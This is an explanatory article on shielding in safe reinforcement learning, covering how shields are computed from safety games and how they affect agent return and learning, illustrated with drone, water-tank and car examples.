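# The performance cost of shielding in safe reinforcement learning

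## What a shield does and how its cost is counted

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. A shield is a separate program that keeps the agent from executing unsafe actions, both while it learns and after it is deployed. It does this either by offering the agent only safe actions or by replacing unsafe actions with safe ones. Engineers compute the shield from a safety specification (a formal statement of what must never happen) and an abstract model (a simplified description of the agent's environment). In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted the idea to RL from work on reactive systems, which are software that responds continuously to its surroundings.

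A shield restricts which actions an agent can take, which can lower the reward it earns, but it also prevents many failures, which can raise the reward. A figure for "the cost of shielding" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these effects it includes.

### Reinforcement learning and the delivery drone

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), uses the example of a drone that has to deliver a package in a city. The city is a grid of cells, some of which contain buildings. The program that flies the drone is the agent. At each step it observes the state (here, the drone's cell) and picks an action: north, east, south or west. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures how well the step went. In the review's demonstrations, the agent receives a positive reward for reaching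 the target, a small negative one for every step, and a negative one for violating safety.

Wind makes the outcome of an action uncertain. If the drone flies north from a cell beside a building, it reaches the next cell with probability *p*, and the wind carries it into the building with probability 1 − *p*. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of such a situation. It consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the drone got there.

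A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. The return is the total reward that the agent collects, usually with later rewards discounted:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a delivery worth 1 adds about 0.82 to the return if it comes after 20 steps and about 0.67 if it comes after 40, so a detour lowers the return even when the package arrives. J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, and the agent aims to find a policy with the highest J.

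At the start, the agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Some of those actions fly the drone into a wall.

### Three ways to pursue safety

Könighofer and colleagues sort the remedies into three kinds: changing the reward, adding a second cost function, and blocking unsafe actions.

Changing the reward usually means adding a penalty for each violation. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) considers a penalty of −100 for a collision and gives several reasons why an agent might collide anyway. It may expect more reward elsewhere, the penalty may have the wrong scale, or the agent's estimates may be poor in situations it has not met. If a shortcut gains 2 units of reward and carries a 1 per cent chance of collision, the average penalty is 1 unit, so an agent that maximises return takes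 the shortcut.

A large penalty does not solve the problem either. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy optimisation, notes that with smooth penalty functions the penalised problem typically matches the constrained one exactly only as the penalty weight goes to infinity. Large weights make training noisier and can make the agent far too cautious. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes an overcautious agent in a grid world with water to avoid. It soon stopped exploring and moved back and forth between two safe cells without getting closer to the goal. However large the penalty is, an agent with no other source of knowledge also has to collide with things to learn about collisions. In the 2017 experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues, a simulated car without a shield earned increasing reward during training but was still crashing at the end, although every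 crash brought a penalty. The unshielded drone in the 2025 review likewise settled on the shortest and narrowest route, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building.

The second approach keeps safety out of the reward. A constrained MDP adds a cost signal c, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and asks for the policy that maximises J(π) subject to

J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

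where E denotes the expected value and d is a budget. One of Bista's exercises shows the effect. Of two policies with returns 90 and 70 and costs 12 and 5, ordinary RL prefers the one that earns 90, but under a budget of 8 only the other is admissible. A common way to train such a policy is the Lagrangian method, which subtracts λ(J_C(π) − d) from the return and adjusts the price λ as training goes on. The price rises when the measured cost exceeds the budget, so the correction comes after the violation. If λ reacts too slowly, violations continue, and if it reacts too strongly, the agent becomes overcautious.

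A budget of zero can express "never collide", but the learner cannot tell which policies meet that budget until it has tried some that do not. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that Lagrangian methods often work well in practice but cannot provably guarantee safety at every moment.

A shield avoids this difficulty because it identifies dangers from the abstract model rather than from accidents. The drone's model includes the buildings and the wind, and the shield blocks any move after which the wind could force a crash, even several steps later. A shield with an absolute guarantee prevents all violations from the first training step, whatever the agent has learned. The guarantee covers only what is in the model, so if the model omits a building, the shield will let the drone fly into it.

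### Dividing the lost return

Suppose that an agent has trained with an absolute shield, that the model is correct, and that the shield stays on. Four policies then matter: the best of all, the best that satisfies the safety specification, the best that the shield allows, and the one the agent actually learned. The gap between the best of all and the learned one splits exactly:

J(best) − J(learned) = [J(best) − J(best safe)] + [J(best safe) − J(best shielded)] + [J(best shielded) − J(learned)]

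J(best) − J(best safe) is the cost of the safety rule, the return lost because the best policy breaks the specification. J(best safe) − J(best shielded) is the cost of excess blocking, the return lost because the shield also forbids some safe behaviour. J(best shielded) − J(learned) is the learning shortfall, the return the shield permits but the agent did not reach within its training budget. None of these differences can be negative here, because the shield allows only safe behaviour and the best policy in a set cannot beat the best policy in a larger set that contains it.

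In an invented example, the drone earns a reward of 1 for a delivery, γ is 0.99, and a crash ends the flight with no reward. The shield's model treats a second drone as if it were trying to collide, although that drone flies a harmless fixed circuit.

| Policy | What the drone does | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all | Narrow gap, 20 steps, crashes on 5% of flights | 0.78 |
| Best safe | Crosses the other drone's circuit, 30 steps | 0.74 |
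| Best shielded | Avoids the circuit altogether, 40 steps | 0.67 |
| Learned with the shield | Avoids the circuit clumsily, 45 steps | 0.64 |
| Learned without a shield | Narrow gap, 20 steps, crashes on one flight in three | 0.55 |

The shielded agent's return is 0.14 below the best possible. The safety rule accounts for 0.04 of this, excess blocking for 0.07 and the learning shortfall for 0.03. Only a change in the specification reduces the loss from the safety rule, which any other method enforcing the same rule would also incur. A more accurate model reduces excess blocking, and better or longer training reduces the learning shortfall.

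Excess blocking can be zero. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical result that, when the specification tolerates no risk and the shield has the exact MDP, one shield can stop every unsafe policy and leave every safe policy unchanged. The guarantee is weaker with a coarser model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if there is some environment, consistent with the abstract model, in which that action could lead to a violation. The action may still be safe in the real environment, as with the second drone above.

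Researchers can also bound this cost without measuring it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call a shield near-optimal if, for every safe policy, the shield allows some policy whose return is lower by at most a stated amount. That amount bounds the cost of excess blocking. For the shields they build from sampled data, the bound in the discounted case is an error term multiplied by 2Z/(1 − γ), where Z is the largest absolute reward. With Z = 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 200, so the error must be very small for the bound to be useful in practice.

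Whether a loss of reward comes from excess blocking or from the safety rule itself depends on the specification. In one demonstration, Könighofer and colleagues gave a drone shields that allowed a collision risk of 0, 3 or 5 per cent within 20 steps. The zero-risk shield sent the drone on the longest route, all the way round a building, and its final reward was lower. That loss comes from the safety rule if the rule is that the drone must never collide, but from excess blocking if the rule permits a 5 per cent risk.

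A shielded agent can earn more than an unshielded one because unshielded agents have a learning shortfall too. An unshielded agent loses nothing to the rule or to blocking, but it still falls short of J(best) by its learning shortfall. In the table that shortfall is 0.23, which is more than the shielded agent's three losses combined, so the shielded agent earns 0.09 more. In general, shielding raises the return reached within a given training budget whenever the unshielded shortfall exceeds the sum of the loss from the rule, the loss from excess blocking and the shielded shortfall. Something similar happened in another of the review's demonstrations, where the hard part of the task was avoiding a hostile second drone. The shield handled the avoidance, and the shielded agent converged in a fraction of the time. The unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward, which suggests that the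 shield sped up learning but did not improve the final policy.

A shield can also enlarge the shortfall. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a restrictive shield may hinder exploration, and that experience of unsafe states sometimes helps an agent to generalise. How the shield and the learner exchange information also matters. In a grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent found the optimal path when it gave the shield a ranked list of three actions and received no penalty for corrections. When it proposed only one action, or was penalised for corrections, it settled on a worse path. The shield permitted the same paths in every case, so the difference came entirely from learning.

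A fixed shield and its environment together form another MDP, so an algorithm proven to converge on MDPs will still converge with the shield in place. This limits the shortfall in theory, but algorithms that use deep neural networks generally have no such proof, and training budgets are finite.

J(best) and J(best safe) are known only for small models, so most experiments compare a shielded agent with an unshielded one after equal training. This measures only the net difference, and a value near zero may mean either that the shield did not reduce performance or that a large loss in performance was offset by a large gain in learning.

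### Two cases in which the figures mislead

Many shields limit the probability of a violation rather than exclude it, and for these the order of the policies may not hold. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps. At each step, action A is harmless and action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The specification allows a total risk of 0.1, so a policy may use B only once. A common kind of probabilistic shield permits an action if the safest continuation would stay within the limit. It ignores the risk already taken, so it permits B at every step, and a policy that always takes B ends in the bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. If B also gives more reward than A, the best shielded policy gets more reward than the best safe one, and the "cost of excess blocking" is negative. The sum in the identity is still correct, but the term is negative because the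 shielded policy violates the specification. Shields that track the risk already taken, such as those of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, avoid the problem.

Penalties in the reported reward cause a different confusion, because they mix how well the agent did the job with how often it crashed. Both drone demonstrations in the review subtract reward for each violation, and so do the 2017 grid worlds, in which only the unshielded agents ever showed negative rewards. In the invented example, suppose a crash subtracts 1 from the reward and happens around the tenth step. The shielded agent's lead grows from 0.09 to about 0.4, though neither agent flies any differently. The value of the narrow gap also drops to about 0.73, below the safe route's 0.74, so the best policy is now a safe one and the calculation no longer shows any performance cost from the safety rule. Bista advises against judging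 safe RL by final reward alone and lists separate measures for task reward, safety cost, violation rate and intervention rate (the share of steps on which the shield changes the agent's action). The identity measures lost task performance only if J contains task reward alone.

### Computation, the fourth cost

A shield also takes time and memory, which the identity leaves out because they aren't measured in the same units as return. The largest part of the work is usually done before training. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a tool that calculates the risk of every action in every state of the model once, stores the results and looks them up afterwards. They add that writing the model can take considerable effort and expertise. Small problems need little computing time. For example, the 2017 grid-world shields took 0.6 and 2 seconds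 to compute.

A shield that uses more computation can block fewer actions. Heck and colleagues tested shields on a drone-delivery model with 1,859 states, using an agent trained for reward alone and a tolerated crash probability of 0.2. The classical zero-risk shield allowed 21 per cent of the agent's choices, answered about 2,700 queries a second and added 1.7 megabytes of memory. A shield that tracked past choices and extended itself between flights allowed 54 per cent and kept within the tolerated risk, but answered only about 700 queries a second and added 432 megabytes. These percentages don't measure the effect on return. A shield may block most of an agent's choices and barely reduce its return if one of the remaining actions is nearly as good, while blocking a single action can reduce return substantially if it closes the only short route.

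## Computing a shield from a specification and a model

A shield with an absolute guarantee has to work whatever the environment does, so its calculation gives rare events the same weight as common ones. In the drone's MDP, the wind pushes the drone off course with probability 1 − *p*. Könighofer and colleagues remove such probabilities and treat the wind as a second player, which picks one of the possible outcomes after the drone has picked its action. The result is a safety game, which the agent wins if play never reaches an unsafe state and loses otherwise.

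Alshiekh and colleagues demonstrate the method on a hot-water tank, an example small enough to work through by hand. The tank holds 100 litres. Each second, between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out whether it is open or closed. The agent sets the valve to open or closed once a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy. It has to learn how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, but the shield needs no information about energy.

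### Writing the rule

Engineers often write the safety specification in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. X *φ* means that *φ* holds at the next step, and G *φ* means that *φ* holds at every step from now on. For example, G(*r* ∨ X *g*) requires that, at every step, either *r* holds now or *g* holds one step later. The rule for the tank has four parts:

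```
G(level > 0)
∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
```

Under the third line, if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that, for a total of three. The fourth line applies the same rule to opening.

All four parts are safety properties, meaning that any violation shows up within a finite stretch of behaviour. "The drone must reach its target within 30 minutes" is also a safety property, because it is violated if the drone has not arrived after 30 minutes. "The drone must eventually reach its target" is not, because a drone that has not arrived yet might still arrive later. Könighofer and colleagues explain that a shield can still help with such goals by blocking actions that would make them impossible, such as draining the battery. To ensure that the drone arrives,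 the engineer has to either assume something about the agent, for instance that it keeps exploring at random, or let the shield force particular actions. It is hard to decide when the shield should force an action, because the agent might have reached the goal unaided a little later.

Standard LTL combines statements that are either true or false, so it cannot do arithmetic with the water level. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore group levels under three labels: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99, and above 99. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024) gives a more general method, which lets the engineer write conditions on numbers and other complex data directly. It then translates them into a true-or-false specification that some system can satisfy if and only if some system can satisfy the original.

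### Turning the rule and the model into a game

Standard procedures can then translate the formula into a safety automaton. An automaton is a machine with a finite number of states that reads the behaviour one step at a time and changes state accordingly. A safety automaton moves to an error state at the first violation and stays there.

The tank's automaton needs six states besides the error state, because it only has to record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds, or at least three. The automaton moves to the error state if the agent closes a valve that has been open for only two seconds, or if the level leaves the range from 1 to 99.

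A second automaton describes the environment. The tank's abstract model has 100 states, one for each level from 0 to 99 litres, rounded down to the nearest litre. With the valve open, the level may stay the same or rise by 1 or 2, because the net flow is between 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0 = 2 litres a second. With the valve closed, it may stay the same or fall by 1. The model leaves out the heater, the water temperature and the probabilities of different flows. An abstract model can be as coarse as the engineer likes, provided it allows everything the real environment can do.

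The product game runs the two automata side by side. Each state pairs a valve status with a water level, which gives 6 × 100 = 600 combinations. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all violations into one error state and add a "paradise state", for a total of 602 states. If the environment does something the model excludes, such as raising the level by five litres in a second, play moves to the paradise state and the agent wins. Without this rule, the environment could win by making such moves, and there might be no shield.

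### Working backwards to the dangerous states

A state is dangerous if the environment can force a violation from it, however the agent plays. The algorithm starts from the error state and works backwards:

```
D := {error}                          # dangerous states found so far
repeat
    for each state s outside D:
        if every action in s has a possible outcome in D:
            add s to D
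until a full pass adds nothing
W := all states outside D             # the winning region
allowed(s) := the actions in s whose possible outcomes all lie in W
```

The loop stops at a fixed point, a set that another pass would leave unchanged. The remaining states are the safe states, which game theorists call the winning region. The last line defines the shield, which in each safe state allows exactly those actions that are certain to lead to another safe state. In this version the agent moves first, as in the work of Könighofer and colleagues. In the formal definition of 2017, the environment moves first by producing the observation the agent responds to, but the backward search works the same way.

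When a state enters D, only the states with a transition into it can be affected, so a careful implementation examines each transition once instead of scanning every state on every pass. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives a running time proportional to the number of edges in the game graph. For the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield in less than a second. Realistic systems are difficult because of the size of the game rather than the search through it.

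On the tank, the search finishes after two passes that add dangerous states to D. The first pass adds the states in which the valve has been open for one or two seconds and the tank holds 98 or 99 litres. The valve has to stay open for a full three seconds, so the tank may reach 100 litres within the next second. The second pass adds the states in which the valve has been open for one second and the tank holds 96 or 97 litres, because two more litres would lead to a state already in D. At the bottom of the tank, the first pass adds the states in which the valve has been closed for one or two seconds with 1 litre left, and the second pass adds the state in which it has been closed for one second with 2 litres left.

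The third pass adds nothing. A valve that has been closed for three seconds or more is free to open, and at 94 litres opening it could lead to a dangerous state, but the agent can simply leave it closed. An open valve at 3 litres is safe for a similar reason, since the agent can leave it open. That makes nine dangerous states with a level between 1 and 99, and the shield follows from them:

| Valve status | Dangerous levels | What the shield allows |
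|---|---|---|
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | None | Open at 1–93, stay closed at 2–99 |
| Open for 1 second | 96–99 | Stay open |
| Open for 2 seconds | 98–99 | Stay open |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | None | Close at 4–99, stay open at 1–97 |
| Closed for 1 second | 1–2 | Stay closed |
| Closed for 2 seconds | 1 | Stay closed |

Simple arithmetic is enough to check the two limits that Alshiekh and colleagues report. An agent that opens the valve must then leave it open for three seconds, and the tank can gain 2 litres a second if nobody draws water. From 93 litres the level can reach 93 + 3 × 2 = 99, which is within the rule, but from 94 it can reach 100. An agent that closes the valve must leave it closed for three seconds, and the tank can lose 1 litre a second. From 4 litres the level can fall to 4 − 3 × 1 = 1, but from 3 it can fall to 0. The shield therefore acts several seconds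 before anything goes wrong. A monitor that checked only whether the next second would break the rule would let the valve open at 97 litres, and the tank could overflow during the following second with the valve still locked open.

Between 4 and 93 litres, the shield allows every choice that the three-second rule permits, so the agent can look for the most economical level within that range. Below 4 litres, the shield requires an open valve to stay open, and at 1 litre it requires a closed valve to open if it is free to move.

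For some specifications, no shield exists. If the valve had to keep each setting for 50 seconds, opening it when the tank held 1 litre could add 100 litres and flood the tank, while leaving it closed could run the tank dry. The backward search would then mark every state as dangerous. Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirement in such cases, where possible. They also recommend a fallback for an agent that ends up outside the winning region, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action.

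The game also assumes that the shield receives the current state without delay. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends absolute shields to delayed observations. Delay makes a shield more restrictive. If the tank's level readings arrived one second late, a reading of 96 with the valve open could mean the tank already held 98 litres, so the shield would have to close the valve at a reading of 96 instead of 98.

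### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this procedure produces shields that are correct and minimally interfering. A correct shield prevents the agent from violating the specification as long as the environment behaves as the abstract model permits, and it always leaves the agent at least one action. A minimally interfering shield blocks an action only if every correct shield for the same model must block it.

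The shield can be proved correct by induction on the steps of play. The starting state is in the winning region, because otherwise the procedure would have reported that no shield exists. Every state in the winning region has at least one action whose outcomes all stay there, because otherwise the search would have added that state to D. The shield allows only such actions, so the next state is also in the winning region, and so is every state after it. The error state is outside the winning region, so play never reaches it. This is true however the agent picks among the allowed actions, so it holds for any learning algorithm.

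To prove minimal interference, suppose that the shield blocks an action. At least one outcome of that action is then a dangerous state, from which the environment can force a violation in a finite number of steps. The proof constructs an MDP in which every outcome that the abstract model permits has the same non-zero probability. This MDP fits the model and everything observed so far, and a violation has some chance of happening in it whatever the agent does after the action. A shield that allowed the action would therefore fail in at least one environment that it has to cover.

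In the tank example, the invented environment would make rises of 0, 1 and 2 litres equally likely whenever the valve is open. If the agent opened the valve at 94 litres, the tank would overflow with probability (1/3)³, or 1 in 27. If it closed the valve at 3 litres, the tank would run dry with probability (1/2)³, or 1 in 8.

The same holds for every safety game. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) explains that forbidding the agent to move from winning to non-winning states in such a game leaves every winning strategy available.

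### Why the shield still blocks safe actions

Minimal interference is defined relative to the abstract model, and the real environment may be much less dangerous than the model allows. Suppose that the household connected to the tank always draws at least half a litre a second, but the model omits this fact. The level can then rise by at most 1.5 litres a second, so opening the valve at 94 litres raises it to at most 98.5. The shield still blocks the action, because the model allows for a household that draws nothing for three seconds. The proof of minimal interference remains valid, because it shows only that the tank would overflow in some environment covered by the model.

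Rounding has a similar effect. A tank holding 3.5 litres would still have half a litre left after three seconds at the highest outflow, which satisfies the original formula. But the model rounds 3.5 litres down to 3 and represents half a litre the same way as an empty tank, so the shield keeps the valve open.

Both are cases of excess blocking, which a better model removes. If the model counted in half-litres and included the household's minimum draw, the shield would let the valve open at 95 litres and close at 3.5. Doubling the number of levels would increase the game from 602 states to 1,202. For the tank, this extra computation is trivial and the gain is small. If the heater is most economical at 50 litres, the agent rarely comes near either limit, so the cruder model reduces its performance by almost nothing.

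An engineer can also make the shield less restrictive through overly optimistic assumptions. If the inflow could actually reach 2.5 litres a second, the level could rise from 93 to 100.5 in three seconds, and the shield described above would not prevent the overflow.

### The origins of shield synthesis

Shields were first proposed as a remedy for faulty hardware. Designers of a complex circuit could often write down a few critical properties but could not prove that the whole circuit satisfied them. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed attaching a small component to the circuit to correct any output that would violate one of these properties. They called the automatic construction of this component shield synthesis and required it to meet the standards of correctness and minimum interference, which later work kept.

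Their main example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The lights must never both be green, they must both be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and they must both be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The tool produced a shield for these rules in a fraction of a second. To illustrate a fault that testing could easily miss, the researchers also gave a controller a bug that, in rare circumstances, switched green directly from the farm road to the highway.

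When a hardware shield corrects an output, it may be unable to determine which output the controller should have produced, a problem that does not arise with the water tank. Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller wrongly turns the highway green as well. The shield can make both lights red or leave only the farm road green, and either could have been the right output. If it continues from the wrong one, it may later change outputs that were correct. Bloem and colleagues solve this by tracking all the possibilities until later outputs rule some of them out. In the worst case, the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of states in the automata for the properties. The shield for RL avoids the problem because it updates its own state according to the action actually carried out. Its main addition is the abstract model of the environment, whereas the hardware shield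 has to work for any sequence of inputs.

The idea of one controller restricting another is older still. Könighofer and colleagues place shielding within supervisory control theory, which studies how a high-level controller can disable some of a lower-level controller's actions.

### Proving safety instead of searching for it

The backward search works only on a finite game, so the tank's model rounds the water level. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) describes a related method that works directly with continuous quantities. The engineer writes the model as a loop in which a controller picks one of several permitted actions and differential equations then describe how the system moves. The engineer then uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that no number of passes through the loop can lead to an unsafe state. A companion technique turns the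 proved model into checks that run alongside the learning agent.

Fulton and Platzer apply this to a car that follows another car. Let *p* be the gap between the two and *v* the rate at which the gap is growing. The following car may always choose to widen the gap, with relative acceleration *A*. It may choose to close the gap, with relative acceleration −*B* for up to *T* seconds, only if

p + vT − BT²/2 − (v − BT)²/(2A) ≥ 0

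The first three terms give the gap after *T* seconds. The last is the further distance the car loses while it reverses the approach with acceleration *A*. Like the sum 93 + 3 × 2 = 99 for the tank, the condition checks that there will still be enough room when the agent can next change course.

One of the run-time checks removes every action that the proof does not cover, much as a shield does. The other compares each observed movement with the differential equations. When the movement doesn't match the equations, the proof no longer applies, and the algorithm lets the agent choose any action. Similarly, in the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, a shield that has reached the paradise state allows every action. In both methods, the formal protection ends when the environment visibly departs from the model.

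Fulton and Platzer prove that every state the agent reaches during learning is safe as long as the model is accurate. They do not prove minimal interference. Their safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every pass through the loop preserves. The winning region is the largest set of states with this property, but a proof can succeed with a smaller set, and the checks would then forbid some actions that are safe even in the model. Fulton and Platzer add that the translation into run-time checks can also introduce false alarms. The approach remains in use. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the same theorem prover to cars steered by neural networks.

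## Connecting the shield to the learning algorithm

The calculation for the water tank produces a list of allowed actions for every state. Before training starts, the engineer has to decide what happens when the agent selects an action that is not on the list, and which action the agent then learns from. These decisions affect the learning shortfall but not safety. Poor choices can leave the agent performing far worse than the best policy its shield allows.

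### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) divides the methods into masking, replacement and projection. In the formulas below, π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's policy chooses action a in state s, and allowed(s) is the list of actions the shield allows in that state.

Masking removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses. It rescales the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1:

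π_mask(a|s) = π(a|s) / Σ π(b|s), with the sum over all b in allowed(s)

Replacement lets the agent propose any action and substitutes another if the proposal is unsafe:

executed action = a if a is in allowed(s), and ψ(s) otherwise

The substitute ψ(s) can be a random safe action or a fixed fallback such as braking. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one.

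Projection substitutes the safe action closest to the proposal:

executed action = the b in allowed(s) that minimises ‖b − a‖

Suppose a drone approaching a building can fly at 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres per second, and the shield allows only the lowest three speeds. The table shows how often the drone would fly at each speed under an invented policy that prefers the unsafe speeds.

| Method | 0 m/s | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s |
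|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without a shield | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Masking | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Random safe action | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed fallback (stop) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranked list | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Masking keeps the agent's preferences among the safe speeds, so 1 m/s remains twice as likely as either alternative. Random replacement evens out the probabilities, so the agent explores more and makes less use of what it has learned. A fixed fallback fills the training data with stops, while a ranked list fills it with the safe speed the agent rates highest.

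Projection makes the agent explore the edge of the safe set far more than its interior. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, an action on the edge often led to a state with few safe actions, so several projections in a row left the agent with very few actions to choose from. Small numerical errors also made some of the minimisation problems unsolvable, so a projecting shield needs a fallback action.

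The methods need different information. Masking needs the complete list of safe actions, which for discrete actions means one check per action. Replacement with a fixed fallback needs only a check of the proposed action and one safe action to substitute. It also works with an already trained agent that has no information about the shield. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which exists for speeds but not for every set of discrete actions.

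Masking is harder when actions are continuous. Krasowski and colleagues stretch or shrink the whole range of actions to fit the safe range:

executed action = low_safe + (a − low) × (high_safe − low_safe) / (high − low)

This simple version requires both ranges to have the same centre. If the drone could choose any speed from 0 to 4 m/s and the safe speeds ran from 0 to 2 m/s, the only safe range centred on 2 would be the single speed 2 m/s. This way of connecting the shield to the learning algorithm would therefore block every safe speed below 2 m/s.

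With any of these methods, the agent may need to observe the shield's memory. The tank's valve must stay open for at least three seconds before it can close, so an agent that saw only the water level would find that the same proposal sometimes closed the valve and sometimes did not. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the learner observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. A rule that depends only on the present state, such as never entering a cell with a building, may not need this memory.

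### What the agent learns from a correction

After each step, the agent stores a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The reward and next state always result from the executed action, but when the shield replaces the agent's proposed action, the record can contain either one. Krasowski and colleagues compare four options: recording the proposed action, recording the proposed action with a penalty subtracted from the reward, recording the executed action, and storing the second and third options as separate records. With discrete masking, the proposed and executed actions are the same.

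Q-learning, a common RL algorithm, shows the difference. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each record moves one estimate towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions b available there. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9. The drone's estimates are 1.0 for flying at 4 m/s and 0.6 for flying at 2 m/s, so it proposes 4 m/s, but the shield substitutes 2 m/s. The reward is −0.1 and the best estimate in the next state is 1, so the target is −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. A penalty of 1 would lower the target to −0.2.

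| Action in the record | New Q for 4 m/s | New Q for 2 m/s | Next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 0.9 | 0.6 | 4 m/s |
| Proposal with penalty | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 m/s |
| Executed action | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2 m/s substituted for 4 again |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2 m/s |
| Executed action with penalty (a mistake) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2 m/s substituted for 4 again |

If the agent records the speed it proposed, it attributes the result of flying at 2 m/s to 4 m/s. The estimate is correct for *proposing* 4 m/s while the shield is on, but wrong for flying at that speed. The agent also learns nothing about flying at 2 m/s, although it has just done so. A neural network may extend the error to similar states where the shield allows 4 m/s.

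If the agent records only the executed action, the estimate for 4 m/s never changes, and the agent may propose that speed forever. The inflated estimate can also spread to earlier states through the maximum in the formula. An agent with a mask avoids this by taking the maximum over safe actions only. In the last row of the table, a programming error attaches the penalty to the wrong action, so the agent learns to avoid a safe and useful speed.

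The substitute also determines whether the agent has a reason to stop making unsafe proposals. Suppose the three safe speeds are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the agent records its proposals without a penalty. Under random replacement, an unsafe proposal is worth the average, 0.5, so the agent does better by proposing the best safe speed, worth 0.8. Under projection, an unsafe proposal is worth the same as 2 m/s, so the agent gains nothing by changing its proposal if 2 m/s is the best safe speed.

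### Why PPO suffers from substituted actions

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an on-policy algorithm, which means it assumes that its current policy, or a very similar one, chose the actions in its data. It makes an action more likely if the result was better than expected and less likely if the result was worse. At its core is the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters θ:

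∇J = E[A(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s)], with a drawn from π

The advantage A measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

In the table of speeds, the drone under projection flies at 2 m/s on 70 per cent of steps, although the policy chose that speed on only 10 per cent. In records of executed actions, 2 m/s therefore appears seven times as often as the policy chose it. If those flights turn out slightly worse than expected, PPO sharply reduces the probability of proposing 2 m/s. Part of that probability goes to 3 and 4 m/s, even though those proposals led to most of the flights at 2 m/s. Recording the proposed speeds instead avoids this distortion.

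Off-policy algorithms can learn from data that a different policy produced, so the shield's substituted actions should harm them less. These algorithms include the deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, and two algorithms for continuous actions, TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC).

### Gradients under projection

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) proved in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that when a stochastic policy's actions are projected onto a safe set, the policy gradient is correct if ∇ log π uses the proposed action and the advantage uses the executed action. This supports recording the proposed action with the reward from the executed action.

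Gros and colleagues showed that in Q-learning, projecting the action with the highest estimate onto the safe set can reduce return. Suppose the estimates for 0, 1 and 2 m/s are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, and the network's estimate for 4 m/s is 0.9, although the agent has never flown at that speed. Projection changes 4 m/s to 2 m/s, even though 1 m/s has a higher estimate than 2 m/s. Gros and colleagues recommend choosing the safe action with the highest estimate instead, which amounts to masking.

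Deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state, need a correction. Algorithms such as TD3 train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return from each action, and then adjust the policy in the direction in which the critic's estimate rises. If the critic evaluates executed actions, the update has to allow for the projection:

∇J = E[∇π(s) · M(s) · ∇A(s, executed action)]

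When the proposal is unsafe and the safe set has flat sides, M = NNᵀ, where the columns of N are mutually perpendicular unit vectors along the boundary. M then removes the part of the gradient that points straight into or out of the safe set. When the proposal is safe, M leaves the gradient unchanged.

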